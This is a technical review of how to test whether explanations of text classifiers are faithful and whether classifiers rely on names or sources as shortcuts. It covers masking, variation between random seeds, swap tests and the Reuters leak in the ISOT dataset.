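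A third score, infidelity, tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It averages the squared difference between the change in probability that the attributions predict and the change that occurs, over many alterations of the text. If an explanation gives "Reuters" a score of 0.30 and removing the name lowers the probability by 0.55, the squared difference for this alteration is (0.30 − 0.55)² = 0.0625. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

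They trace the disagreement to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the term "faithfulness" does not settle these choices, so whoever runs the test has to justify them by how the explanation will be used. Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, stating the principal reasons. They reconstructed the test implicit in one bank's procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of the choices in that test but did not settle others.

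A builder checking whether the news classifier relies on names as a shortcut needs to know whether the label changes when a name is removed, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant score. Sufficiency matters more if an editor will see only the highlighted words, because those words should be enough to produce the label. The builder should choose the score before seeing the results, since it is otherwise easy to pick one on which the preferred method does best.

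### Unnatural text

Deleting the four names from the running example leaves "reported on that will open an office in". If the probability of "news" falls, the cause may be the loss of the names, or it may be that the remaining text is unlike the training data, or "out of distribution".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem with a BERT model that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in fine-tuning. Suppose one trained model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the lone mask 0.50, so the importance of "excellent" is 0.45. Another model, trained with a different random seed, might also give "excellent" 0.95 but give the mask 0.80, so the importance would be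 only 0.15. The two models could agree on every real word and still produce different explanations, because neither learned its score for the lone mask from data. People who read an explanation do not expect it to contain such accidents.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from an input, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall to mean that the altered input was less unfamiliar to the model. Two methods lowered accuracy least: replacing words with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Deleting words outright lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and setting their embeddings to zero by up to 10.5 points more. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging over the results was often more than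 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words add evidence of their own.

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. On a task with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the highest comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Much of the original score had apparently come from how easily strange inputs confused the classifier. However, the retrained classifier is a different model, so this remedy helps only builders willing to deploy it. It can't test explanations of decisions an older classifier has already made.

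In the same experiments, LIME, a standard method, often fell short of the best possible sufficiency score. With about 1,000 runs of the model, trying random sets of words gave a better score in nine of ten comparisons. This does not make LIME useless, because it is not designed to maximize sufficiency. But when a method searches for the explanation with the highest score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

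*Soft* versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores remove words only partly. In the versions described in *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.8 in the sufficiency test and 0.2 in the comprehensiveness test. This avoids deleting whole words, but an embedding with a fifth of its numbers set to zero does not belong to any real word either. When the question is about a name, the simplest way to keep the text natural is to replace the name with another, as with "Reuters" and "The Gazette".

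### Agreement between methods and checks with randomised models

If two methods highlight the same words, the result is less likely to depend on the settings of one of them. This agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to texts with missing words, so unnatural text could mislead both in the same way. Agreement between occlusion and integrated gradients is better evidence. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods answer different questions.

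Researchers often measure agreement by comparing the top quarter of the words in each explanation. The Jaccard overlap is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. In the twelve-word example, each list has three words, so if the lists share two, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. Two random lists from a long text would overlap by about 14%.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used this measure for two checks. One compares explanations from two classifiers that differ only in the random starting weights of their output layers. The other compares a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which has the same encoder but output layers with new random weights. An explanation of what the classifier has learned should change much more in the second comparison. These are the average overlaps for four datasets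 and four encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68% | 69% |
| Gradients averaged over noisy inputs | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only Kernel SHAP behaved as expected. The gradient methods highlighted much the same words whether the output layers were trained or random. Some overlap was expected, because both classifiers used the same encoder. Even so, a gradient explanation that hardly changes when the output layers are random is poor evidence of how the classifier chose its label.

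Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of importance until the label changed. Even on untrained classifiers, every method needed fewer deletions than a random order. This is consistent with the methods being faithful, because an untrained classifier still computes a label from the words, and a faithful method should identify which words affect that label. A good deletion score therefore shows that the explanation fits the classifier, but the classifier itself may still be useless.

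Training can make explanations more consistent. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a special training procedure raised the overlap between the explanations of four differently initialised classifiers from 33–44% to 41–56%. Scoring whole sentences also tends to help. In one comparison reported in *More Than Words*, two equivalent classifiers had the same sentences in their top quarter in 53% of cases. But short lists are more likely to match by chance. A four-sentence review has one sentence in its top quarter, so two random choices would match a quarter of the time.

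### Comparisons of explanation methods since 2020

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues carried out the first comparison of several families of explanation methods that covered three classification tasks and three types of network, including BERT. They tested five properties:

- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- how well the explanation predicts the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by the loss of performance as the software masks more of the top-ranked words
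- whether models with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text
- whether texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

They rescaled each result to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the five. For BERT, some of the averages were:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
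| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods performed best on average. But that average is hard to interpret because it combines faithfulness with agreement with people, and they found that a method could do well on one and badly on the other. On film reviews, random scores beat both occlusion and Shapley values, so ranking higher is not enough reason to choose a method. They also did not test integrated gradients.

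Results from 2021 suggest the opposite. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from film-review sentences until BERT's label changed. This took 22% of the tokens on average when they were removed in the order given by Kernel SHAP, 38% with integrated gradients, 50% with plain gradients and 61% in random order. Hase and colleagues found that LIME was the best of the ready-made scoring methods they tried. On sentence pairs its comprehensiveness was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for integrated gradients. The studies differed in how they removed words, how they turned gradients into one score per word, and whether they measured probabilities, labels or overall performance. Builders therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a method, and should run the deletion test, with a random baseline, on their own classifier and texts.

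### A demonstration on hospital records

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) show what LIME produces on long, untidy documents. They fine-tuned ModernBERT on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient stayed in hospital longer than the median.

They first took 20 summaries and removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time. Removing the first one or two usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, but removals after the third or fourth made little difference. Removing random tokens lowered confidence less and more gradually. LIME had found words that mattered, but a doctor reading all ten would have given most of them too much weight. Confidence can also stay level after an important word is removed if another word supports the same prediction, as in the example with two pairs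 of words.

They then counted which tokens appeared most often among the 200 in these lists. Many were function words and symbols, such as "and", "no" and underscores. After filtering these out, words such as "pain" and "blood" ranked highest. Miok and colleagues treat the function words as a weakness of explanations that score single tokens. They may be right, but the classifier may also have relied on these tokens. "No" can reverse the meaning of a finding, and symbols can reveal how a hospital formats its notes. Filtering them out makes the explanation more plausible but could remove evidence that the classifier used a shortcut.

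For the last demonstration, they wrote a short note about an invented patient with chest pain and had LIME make 500 copies with missing words. The classifier put the probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 of them (17%). One of these still scored 0.778 without the word "chest", the mention of shortness of breath and most of the treatment plan. LIME fits its linear model to such copies, so the explanation depends partly on scores for notes that no doctor would write.

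This small demonstration used one classifier, one explanation method and 20 summaries. Miok and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy, and one trained on a few hundred documents may have learned little worth explaining. They also do not give the probability for the complete note. If it was 0.80, scores above 0.75 would not be surprising for copies that kept most of the words. The researchers list instability between runs among LIME's faults, but did not run LIME repeatedly on the same summary to measure it. The demonstration gives good reasons to check LIME on clinical text, but does not establish how often it fails there.

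### Two hundred versions of one news classifier

Training involves chance, so retraining a classifier on the same data produces a slightly different one. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues studied how this affects explanations. Their task was to separate news from opinion, as in the running example. They published the study in French and released an English translation in 2024.

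In one study, researchers collected 10,000 French articles, half news and half opinion, from the website of RTBF, a Belgian public broadcaster. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model with RoBERTa's design, 200 times on 8,000 of these articles, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the starting weights of the output layers, the order of the training articles, and which neurons were switched off at each step to prevent overfitting. On 1,000 test articles, accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the best of them from the worst, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one of them.

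Bogaert and colleagues then explained the models' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a model's score back to the words in the text. They took two short passages that the models had all classified as news and measured how strongly the explanations from different models correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that all models gave the same pattern of scores, and 0 that the patterns were unrelated. The correlation was 0.15 for one passage and 0.39 for the other. Among the 100 most accurate models, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.42.

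For an article about a parliamentary motion, the models trained with two of the seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. A model trained with a third seed emphasised political actors, including the government and the European Union. Someone who saw only the third explanation might conclude that the classifier relies on the institutions a text names.

For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the shares of adjectives, verbs and first-person pronouns, the use of exclamation and quotation marks, and average word length. It was 88.9% accurate. Training on the same articles always produces the same weights, so the model's explanation of a text never changes. A different sample of articles would give different weights, but the study did not measure how different.

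They then used the language models to improve the simple one. They averaged the LRP scores of each word over the test articles for ten of the models and listed the 50 highest-scoring words for each label that ranked high in at least five models. The list for news contained weekdays, "GMT", "according to", the news agency AFP and many verbs of reporting. The list for opinion contained "disaster", "imagine", "in short" and the exclamation mark. After reading the lists, they defined nine new features:

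- time expressions such as "Monday", whose meaning does not depend on when the writer is speaking
- time expressions such as "today", whose meaning does
- verbs of quoting
- verbs of thinking
- passive verbs
- discourse markers such as "of course"
- three averages over the words of a text, for how concrete, how easy to picture and how familiar they are.

They tested the models on the RTBF articles and on 1,000 articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*:

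| Model | RTBF | *Le Soir* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 19 features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression, 28 features | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| Best CamemBERT | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The gain on RTBF was not statistically significant, and it is hard to trust because the new features came from explanations of the same test articles. The gain on *Le Soir* was significant and does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the explanations reflected real differences between news and opinion, even though the individual models disagreed about single passages.

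The study is only indirectly relevant to hybrids with entity features, because most of its 28 features concern grammar and style, and the closest to named entities are time expressions. The correlations come from only two passages of about 50 tokens each, both classified as news, and from one explanation method. They show that explanations can vary greatly between equally accurate models, but there are too few of them to estimate a typical correlation.

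### What variation between seeds means

Bogaert and colleagues argue that explaining a single model is not enough, and may be arbitrary, when many equally good models would produce different explanations. They leave open whether the variation comes from a flaw in LRP or from real differences between the models.

Explanations can differ because the models themselves differ, even when their predictions agree. Suppose "Reuters" and "reported" always occur together in the training data. A logistic regression with weights of 2 and 0 for the two words would give every such text the same logit as one with weights of 0 and 2. Their explanations would differ completely, and both would be exact. Sundararajan and colleagues' principle that models with identical outputs should get identical explanations doesn't apply here, because it covers only models that agree on every possible input, and these two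 would give different logits to a text with only one of the words. Two fine-tuned models that agree on a label may differ in the same way.

A builder can test which it is by applying the deletion test to both models. Suppose the explanation for model A highlights "Reuters" and the one for model B highlights "reported", with these results:

| Deleted word | Fall in A's probability | Fall in B's probability |
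|---|---|---|
| "Reuters" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "reported" | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Each explanation correctly describes its own model, so the models differ. If B's probability had also fallen by 0.40 without "Reuters" and by 0.05 without "reported", B's explanation would have been wrong.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, give examples of both kinds. They again fine-tuned 200 models for each task. In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words, and the label depended only on whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". All the models they compared were 100% accurate, and their LRP explanations were almost identical, giving a high score only to the name. LRP therefore does not by itself produce large variation when one word decides the label.

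They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" was the only sign of the second class. The models still separated the classes perfectly, but explanations for the second class became much less stable. LRP can only score words that are in the text, and here the reason for the label was a missing word, so the instability is largely a fault of the form of explanation. The same problem could affect a news classifier that recognises opinion partly by the absence of a source.

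Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for models that separated French news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, while opinion depends more on relations between words. The two tasks also differed in language and text length, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

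The 2023 study correlated pairs of explanations, whereas these results correlate each explanation with the average of the others, as Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert recommend in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. This gives higher numbers. If every pair in a large set of explanations correlates at r, each explanation correlates with the average at about √r. The earlier values of 0.15 and 0.39 would become about 0.39 and 0.62, and the value of about 0.7 that Loncour and colleagues found for sentences without "John" corresponds to roughly 0.5 between pairs.

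The same work compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layers while the encoder stayed fixed. Across 100 seeds, the seven highest-scoring words in each explanation included only ten different words from a 51-token text when the encoder was fixed. With full fine-tuning, most of the words in the text were among the top seven at least once. Changes to the encoder during fine-tuning therefore seem to cause much of the variation. A fixed encoder makes explanations more stable but not more faithful, since any error in how LRP explains that encoder will be much the same for every seed.

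Research outside text classification also finds that most of the variation in explanations comes from the models. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) explains predictions about students in online courses. There, changing the model's random seed altered feature importance far more than changing the explanation method's seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied the starting weights, the order of examples and which neurons were switched off, training 100 networks for each. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced agreement about the most important features more than varying either of the others. The effects of the three differed less on images. Starting weights may matter less for a fine-tuned language model, which always starts from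 the same pretrained weights.

Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* describes three networks that classify chest X-rays about equally well. The first network has the most stable explanations under one attribution method, but a different network does under another. A report that a classifier "has stable explanations" should therefore name the method and the number of seeds. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes using sets of equally accurate models to test whether explanation methods are faithful.

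Variation between seeds matters more for claims about the task than for claims about one classifier. If a journalist disputes the label on one article, the explanation should be faithful to the deployed classifier, which made the decision, even if explanations of 199 other models would differ. The journalist may still object that the choice among those models was arbitrary, but that is an objection to the classifier rather than to its explanation. Testing a claim about the task itself, such as that verbs of quoting distinguish news from opinion, requires several models. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200, each with two four-minute passes through the data, which took about 27 hours on one graphics processor. Ten models would take about 80 minutes and would be enough to reveal differences as large as those they found.

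## Checking whether the classifier decides by names and sources

A faithful explanation can show that a classifier labelled one sentence as news because it contains "Reuters". To find out whether the classifier relies on names in general, a developer has to test it on many texts. The main tests are swapping names, hiding them, training a model on names alone, and testing the classifier on texts from a different period or source.

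### Why names become shortcuts

Names are easy for a classifier to learn from. "Reuters" looks the same in every article, may occur in thousands of them, and often goes with one label because of how the data was collected. If all the news comes from one agency and all the opinion from a few columnists, their names separate the two classes almost perfectly. Training rewards only correct labels, so it doesn't push the classifier toward harder evidence, such as whether a sentence reports an event or judges it.

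The link between a name and a label can also change quickly. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in real and fake news posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network:

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
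| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

A classifier that learned from the earlier posts to treat "Donald Trump" as a sign of real news would misclassify two thirds of the 2018 posts that name him. Some of the early figures are based on very few posts (3% of 29 is a single post), but the shifts for Hong Kong and Nanjing are also large and are based on many more.

The weight of an explicit "Reuters" feature can reveal this kind of shortcut. But the feature also makes the shortcut directly available to the classifier, and entity counts can introduce it less visibly. News-agency articles often open with a line such as "DUBLIN (Reuters) -", which adds one place and one organisation to the counts. A classifier trained on agency copy could give both types a positive weight for that reason alone. The builder would see only that places and organisations count towards "news", which seems reasonable.

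### Swapping names within a type

A swap test replaces a name with another of the same type, reruns the classifier, and repeats this over many texts. Swapping "Reuters" for "The Gazette" keeps the mention of an organisation, so a change in the score suggests that the classifier is responding to that particular name. In a hybrid that uses only entity counts, a swap should not change the score. If it does, the recogniser has missed one of the two names or given it the wrong type.

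One replacement is not enough, because "The Gazette" may itself count as evidence for "opinion". The builder should try several real names and some invented ones, and leave out texts in which the new name would make no sense. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took these precautions when they put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They excluded sentences that a swap would make false, such as one that calls the named person the US president, and wrote a male and a female version of each of the others. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the politician. For each sentence, the inconsistency is the entropy of the labels:

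H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of names for which the model outputs label k. H is 0 if every name gets the same label, and 1 if half the names get "neutral" and half "negative". Averaging H over the sentences gives one score per model and language.

Every model was inconsistent in all six languages tested. On average, the models labelled the same sentences more negatively when they named right-wing and far-right politicians, and more positively when they named left-wing and centrist ones. Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced the real names with invented ones that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country. This reduced inconsistency and, in most cases, slightly raised accuracy. Much of the effect therefore came from what the models had learned about these politicians, although female names still got slightly more positive labels than male ones.

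A person's name can also suggest gender, ethnicity and age, so a careful test separates these signals. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, uses several versions of each case. One replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", which is also common among Black women. A second keeps "Keisha" but changes the stated gender, and a third removes the name and gender but keeps the age. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 320 first names from eight groups defined by race and gender. Men and women of the same racial group get the same surname, so the surname cannot cause a difference between them.

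### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

A label may change after a swap just because the classifier is sensitive to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. A harmless paraphrase of one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

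One recommended check compares every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The shares should match because paraphrases that alter more of the text change more answers. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, only five of 120 tests still showed a significant effect under this comparison, and none of the five concerned gender. A paraphrase can also alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter, so an edit that changes no more answers than its paraphrase may still have a small effect.

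Counting changed labels can also miss a real effect. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender from male to female lowered one model's logit for "professor", relative to "nurse", by about 0.5. Most biographies had logits far from zero, so the swap changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The builder of a news classifier should therefore record how much each swap changes the logit and in which direction. If replacing "Reuters" with other names lowers the logit for "news" by 0.5 on average, while paraphrases raise it as often as they lower it, the name affects the classifier even if few labels change.

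### Swaps in hiring and hate-speech detection

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applicants. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave the two different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White-coded name in 953 of them and the Black-coded name in 443, so the gap was

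(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

Random sensitivity to wording would favour each group about equally often, so it is a poor explanation for a gap this lopsided. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points. The 3.01-point gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, which treated the two applicants differently in about 15% of pairs. A builder should report both the gap and the share of pairs treated differently, because differences in opposite directions largely cancel out and the gap alone would hide most of them.

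Classifiers can also respond to words for groups of people. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. Yet swapping only the group changed the classification for 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The worst model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. An entity recogniser would miss most of these group terms, so controlling for them requires a feature for the group being mentioned.

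The matched wording was essential to this result. Across the whole test suite, the models also seemed to flag harmless texts about some groups more often than texts about others. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences, because the suite contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Both this study and the hiring study tested prompted language models, so their figures do not apply to a fine-tuned BERT, but the same tests can be run on one.

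### Masking names

A masking test replaces every name with a neutral placeholder or a type tag such as ORGANISATION. If the builder masks names only in the test texts, F1 may fall because the classifier used the names or because it had never seen the replacements. Retraining on masked texts removes the second explanation, but it produces a new classifier, whose F1 shows whether the rest of the text is enough for the task.

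González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, used this test on classifiers of true and false posts about COVID-19. SHAP scores for a RoBERTa-based classifier had shown that it relied on names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix", as well as on fragments of links. They deleted links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, replaced the remaining names with four type tags, and trained again. They did this with three datasets, each time testing on the other two as well:

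| Training data | Test data | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.50 | 96.95 |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 |
| CTF | CTF | 96.50 | 96.50 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.14 | 90.29 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 |
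| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 |

Scores on outside data rose in five of six cases, and scores on the classifier's own dataset fell or stayed the same, as one would expect after removing a shortcut. However, the original scores on outside data were very low. Random guessing would score about 50, and the original classifiers scored below that in four of the six outside tests. The masked classifiers still did in one.

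In most rows of the table, the effect of names can't be separated from that of links and hashtags, because both were changed at once. The last three rows come closest to isolating names, since links, hashtags and user names had already been removed from COVID-19 Fake News. Training on that dataset with masked names lowered the score on its own test texts by 8.9 points, which suggests that much of the original score depended on names.

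Removing names can itself change a model's score, so a text without names is not a neutral starting point either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some language models gave lower scores when a name was present, while others gave higher ones. Masking therefore shows the effect of having a name at all, and comparing one name with another still requires swapping them.

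### Training on names alone

For this test, the builder reduces each text to its names, so the running example becomes "Reuters, Monday, Apple, Dublin", and trains a simple classifier on these names. If this classifier does much better than always guessing the most common label, names predict the label in this dataset. The full classifier may or may not use them, but a high score from it on such data is no evidence that it has learned anything else.

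Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, ran the same kind of test on phrases. Their task was to predict who would win claims at the UK Employment Tribunal from case summaries based on the published judgments. Because judges write a judgment after deciding the case, phrases such as "respondents failed to" can give away the outcome. A language model picked out 200 such phrases from the 5,000 three-word phrases used as features. A logistic regression that saw only these 200 did better than legal experts who read the summaries. Removing the phrases and retraining lowered F1 only negligibly.

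The phrases were enough for a good prediction, but the classifier did not need them. The second finding is uncertain because the list of phrases was unreliable. Two legal reviewers checked a sample of 30, and the language model agreed with one on 67% and with the other on 53%. Other giveaway phrases may well have stayed in the text. An entity recogniser that misses names would cause the same problem in a masking test.

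A classifier trained on legal cases could also use judges' names as a shortcut. In the French cases described in *The Judge Variable* (2025), 20 judges (1.5% of the total) decided 47.6% of the cases, so a classifier could learn those judges' habits from their names. French law forbids reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, and the researchers replaced the names with pseudonyms. A developer who wants to add a feature for each judge may therefore face a legal obstacle as well as a technical one.

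### Splitting by time and by source

Builders usually choose test texts at random, so the same names and publishers appear in training and testing, and a shortcut based on them works equally well in both. To detect such shortcuts, builders can compare the result of a random split with the results of a time split and a source split. In a time split, the classifier trains on texts from before a certain date and is tested on later ones. In a source split, all texts from some publishers are kept for testing. The time split can reveal reliance on names, whose link with the label may change within a year, and the source split can reveal reliance on a publisher's style, which may stay the same for decades.

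| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap within a type | Scores move more than after a paraphrase | The classifier uses particular names |
| Swap within a type | Scores hardly move | It does not use these names, but may recognise the source in other ways |
| Masking the test texts only | F1 falls | The classifier uses names, or the tags confuse it |
| Masking, then training again | F1 rises on outside data | Names were a shortcut |
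| Names alone | High F1 | Names predict the label in this dataset |
| Time split | F1 falls | Something in the older texts no longer holds, possibly a link with a name |
| Source split | F1 falls | The classifier relied on signs of the source, or the new source differs in other ways |

### ENDEF

Zhu and colleagues used a names-only model to reduce a classifier's reliance on names. Their method, ENDEF, has two branches during training. The content branch is an ordinary classifier, such as BERT, that reads the whole text and produces a logit r_P. The entity branch sees only the names and produces a logit r_E. Training combines them into a probability that the post is fake:

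p = σ(αr_P + (1 − α)r_E)

Here σ is the logistic function and α is 0.8. An additional term in the training objective trains the entity branch to predict the label by itself. When the classifier is in use, the entity branch is removed and the probability is σ(r_P).

Suppose a fake post from 2018 names Donald Trump. The entity branch, trained on earlier posts, gives it a logit of −3, and the content branch gives it 0.5. The combined logit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, which is a 0.45 probability of being fake, so the classifier labels the post "real". Without the entity branch, the probability is 0.62, and the classifier gives the correct label, "fake".

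Hybrids normally add entity features so that names can inform the decision in a readable way. In ENDEF, Zhu and colleagues instead used them to absorb the influence of names during training, then discarded them. The remaining end-to-end classifier is as hard to explain as before.

They trained on Weibo posts up to 2017 and tested on posts from 2018. BERT's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 0.760 to 0.771 over ten runs. On GossipCop, an English dataset, it rose from 0.787 to 0.797. On ten months of live data from 2021, in which only 774 of 31,751 items were fake, it improved by 0.6% in relative terms. These gains are small given how large the reversal for Donald Trump was. One reason may be that the content branch still reads the names. As with the hybrids that join entity counts to an embedding, the training objective does not fix how much of a name's effect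 goes to each branch. A swap test on the finished classifier would show how much names still affect its decisions, but the researchers did not report one. They also dropped or masked random words and names during training, but did not measure how much of the gain came from that.

Gong, Qi and colleagues (2025) later pursued the same aim in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*. They gave training examples different weights to reduce biases tied to particular news domains, and tested on domains absent from training. ENDEF has become a standard baseline, for instance in *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025).

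### Removing "Reuters" from a fake-news dataset

ISOT is a widely used collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which many classifiers score above 0.98. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also has a topic field, and no topic appears in both classes, so a classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

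Verma left out the topic field, deleted the agency's name wherever it occurred, and removed duplicate articles. After these changes, the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

The name "Reuters" was only the most obvious of many differences between the publishers. Reuters writes "said" after quotations and names the weekday of an event, while the fake-news sites mention videos, featured images and the picture agency Getty. Deleting the 100 words with the largest weights lowered F1 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 still left it at 0.926. Deleting words could not have solved the problem, because every real article came from one publisher and every fake one from others. A classifier that recognises Reuters' style would therefore get the same score as one that recognises true reports. With the name removed from its input, the classifier would pass a swap test on "Reuters" but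 still decide by source.

Verma then tested a linear classifier and a fine-tuned DistilBERT on other kinds of articles. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is based on ranking the articles by that score, from highest to lowest. At each fake article, one calculates the share of articles up to and including that one that are fake, and average precision is the mean of these shares.

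| Test articles | Average precision, linear | Average precision, DistilBERT | ROC-AUC, linear | ROC-AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Other topics | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

The time split revealed almost nothing, because the publishers' styles barely changed during the period. On new topics, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision and the linear classifier lost 5.2. Average precision falls when fake articles become rarer, and their share dropped from 46% to 12% in this test, so these losses only partly reflect worse ranking, though Verma attributes them entirely to it. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by 3.5 points for DistilBERT and 1.2 for the linear classifier, so DistilBERT did lose more ranking ability.

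The more powerful model seems to have learned the shortcut more thoroughly. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics, but only 0.26 on the new topics, where it labelled nearly everything fake. A better threshold would have raised this to 0.80, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new topics. Simple models did not always do better. The linear classifier in the table outperformed DistilBERT with all five random seeds, but logistic regression, at 0.902, did worse than the best DistilBERT run, at 0.923.

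Both kinds of model failed on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model was more accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 in the ISOT articles, so the difference in length and genre may explain part of the failure.

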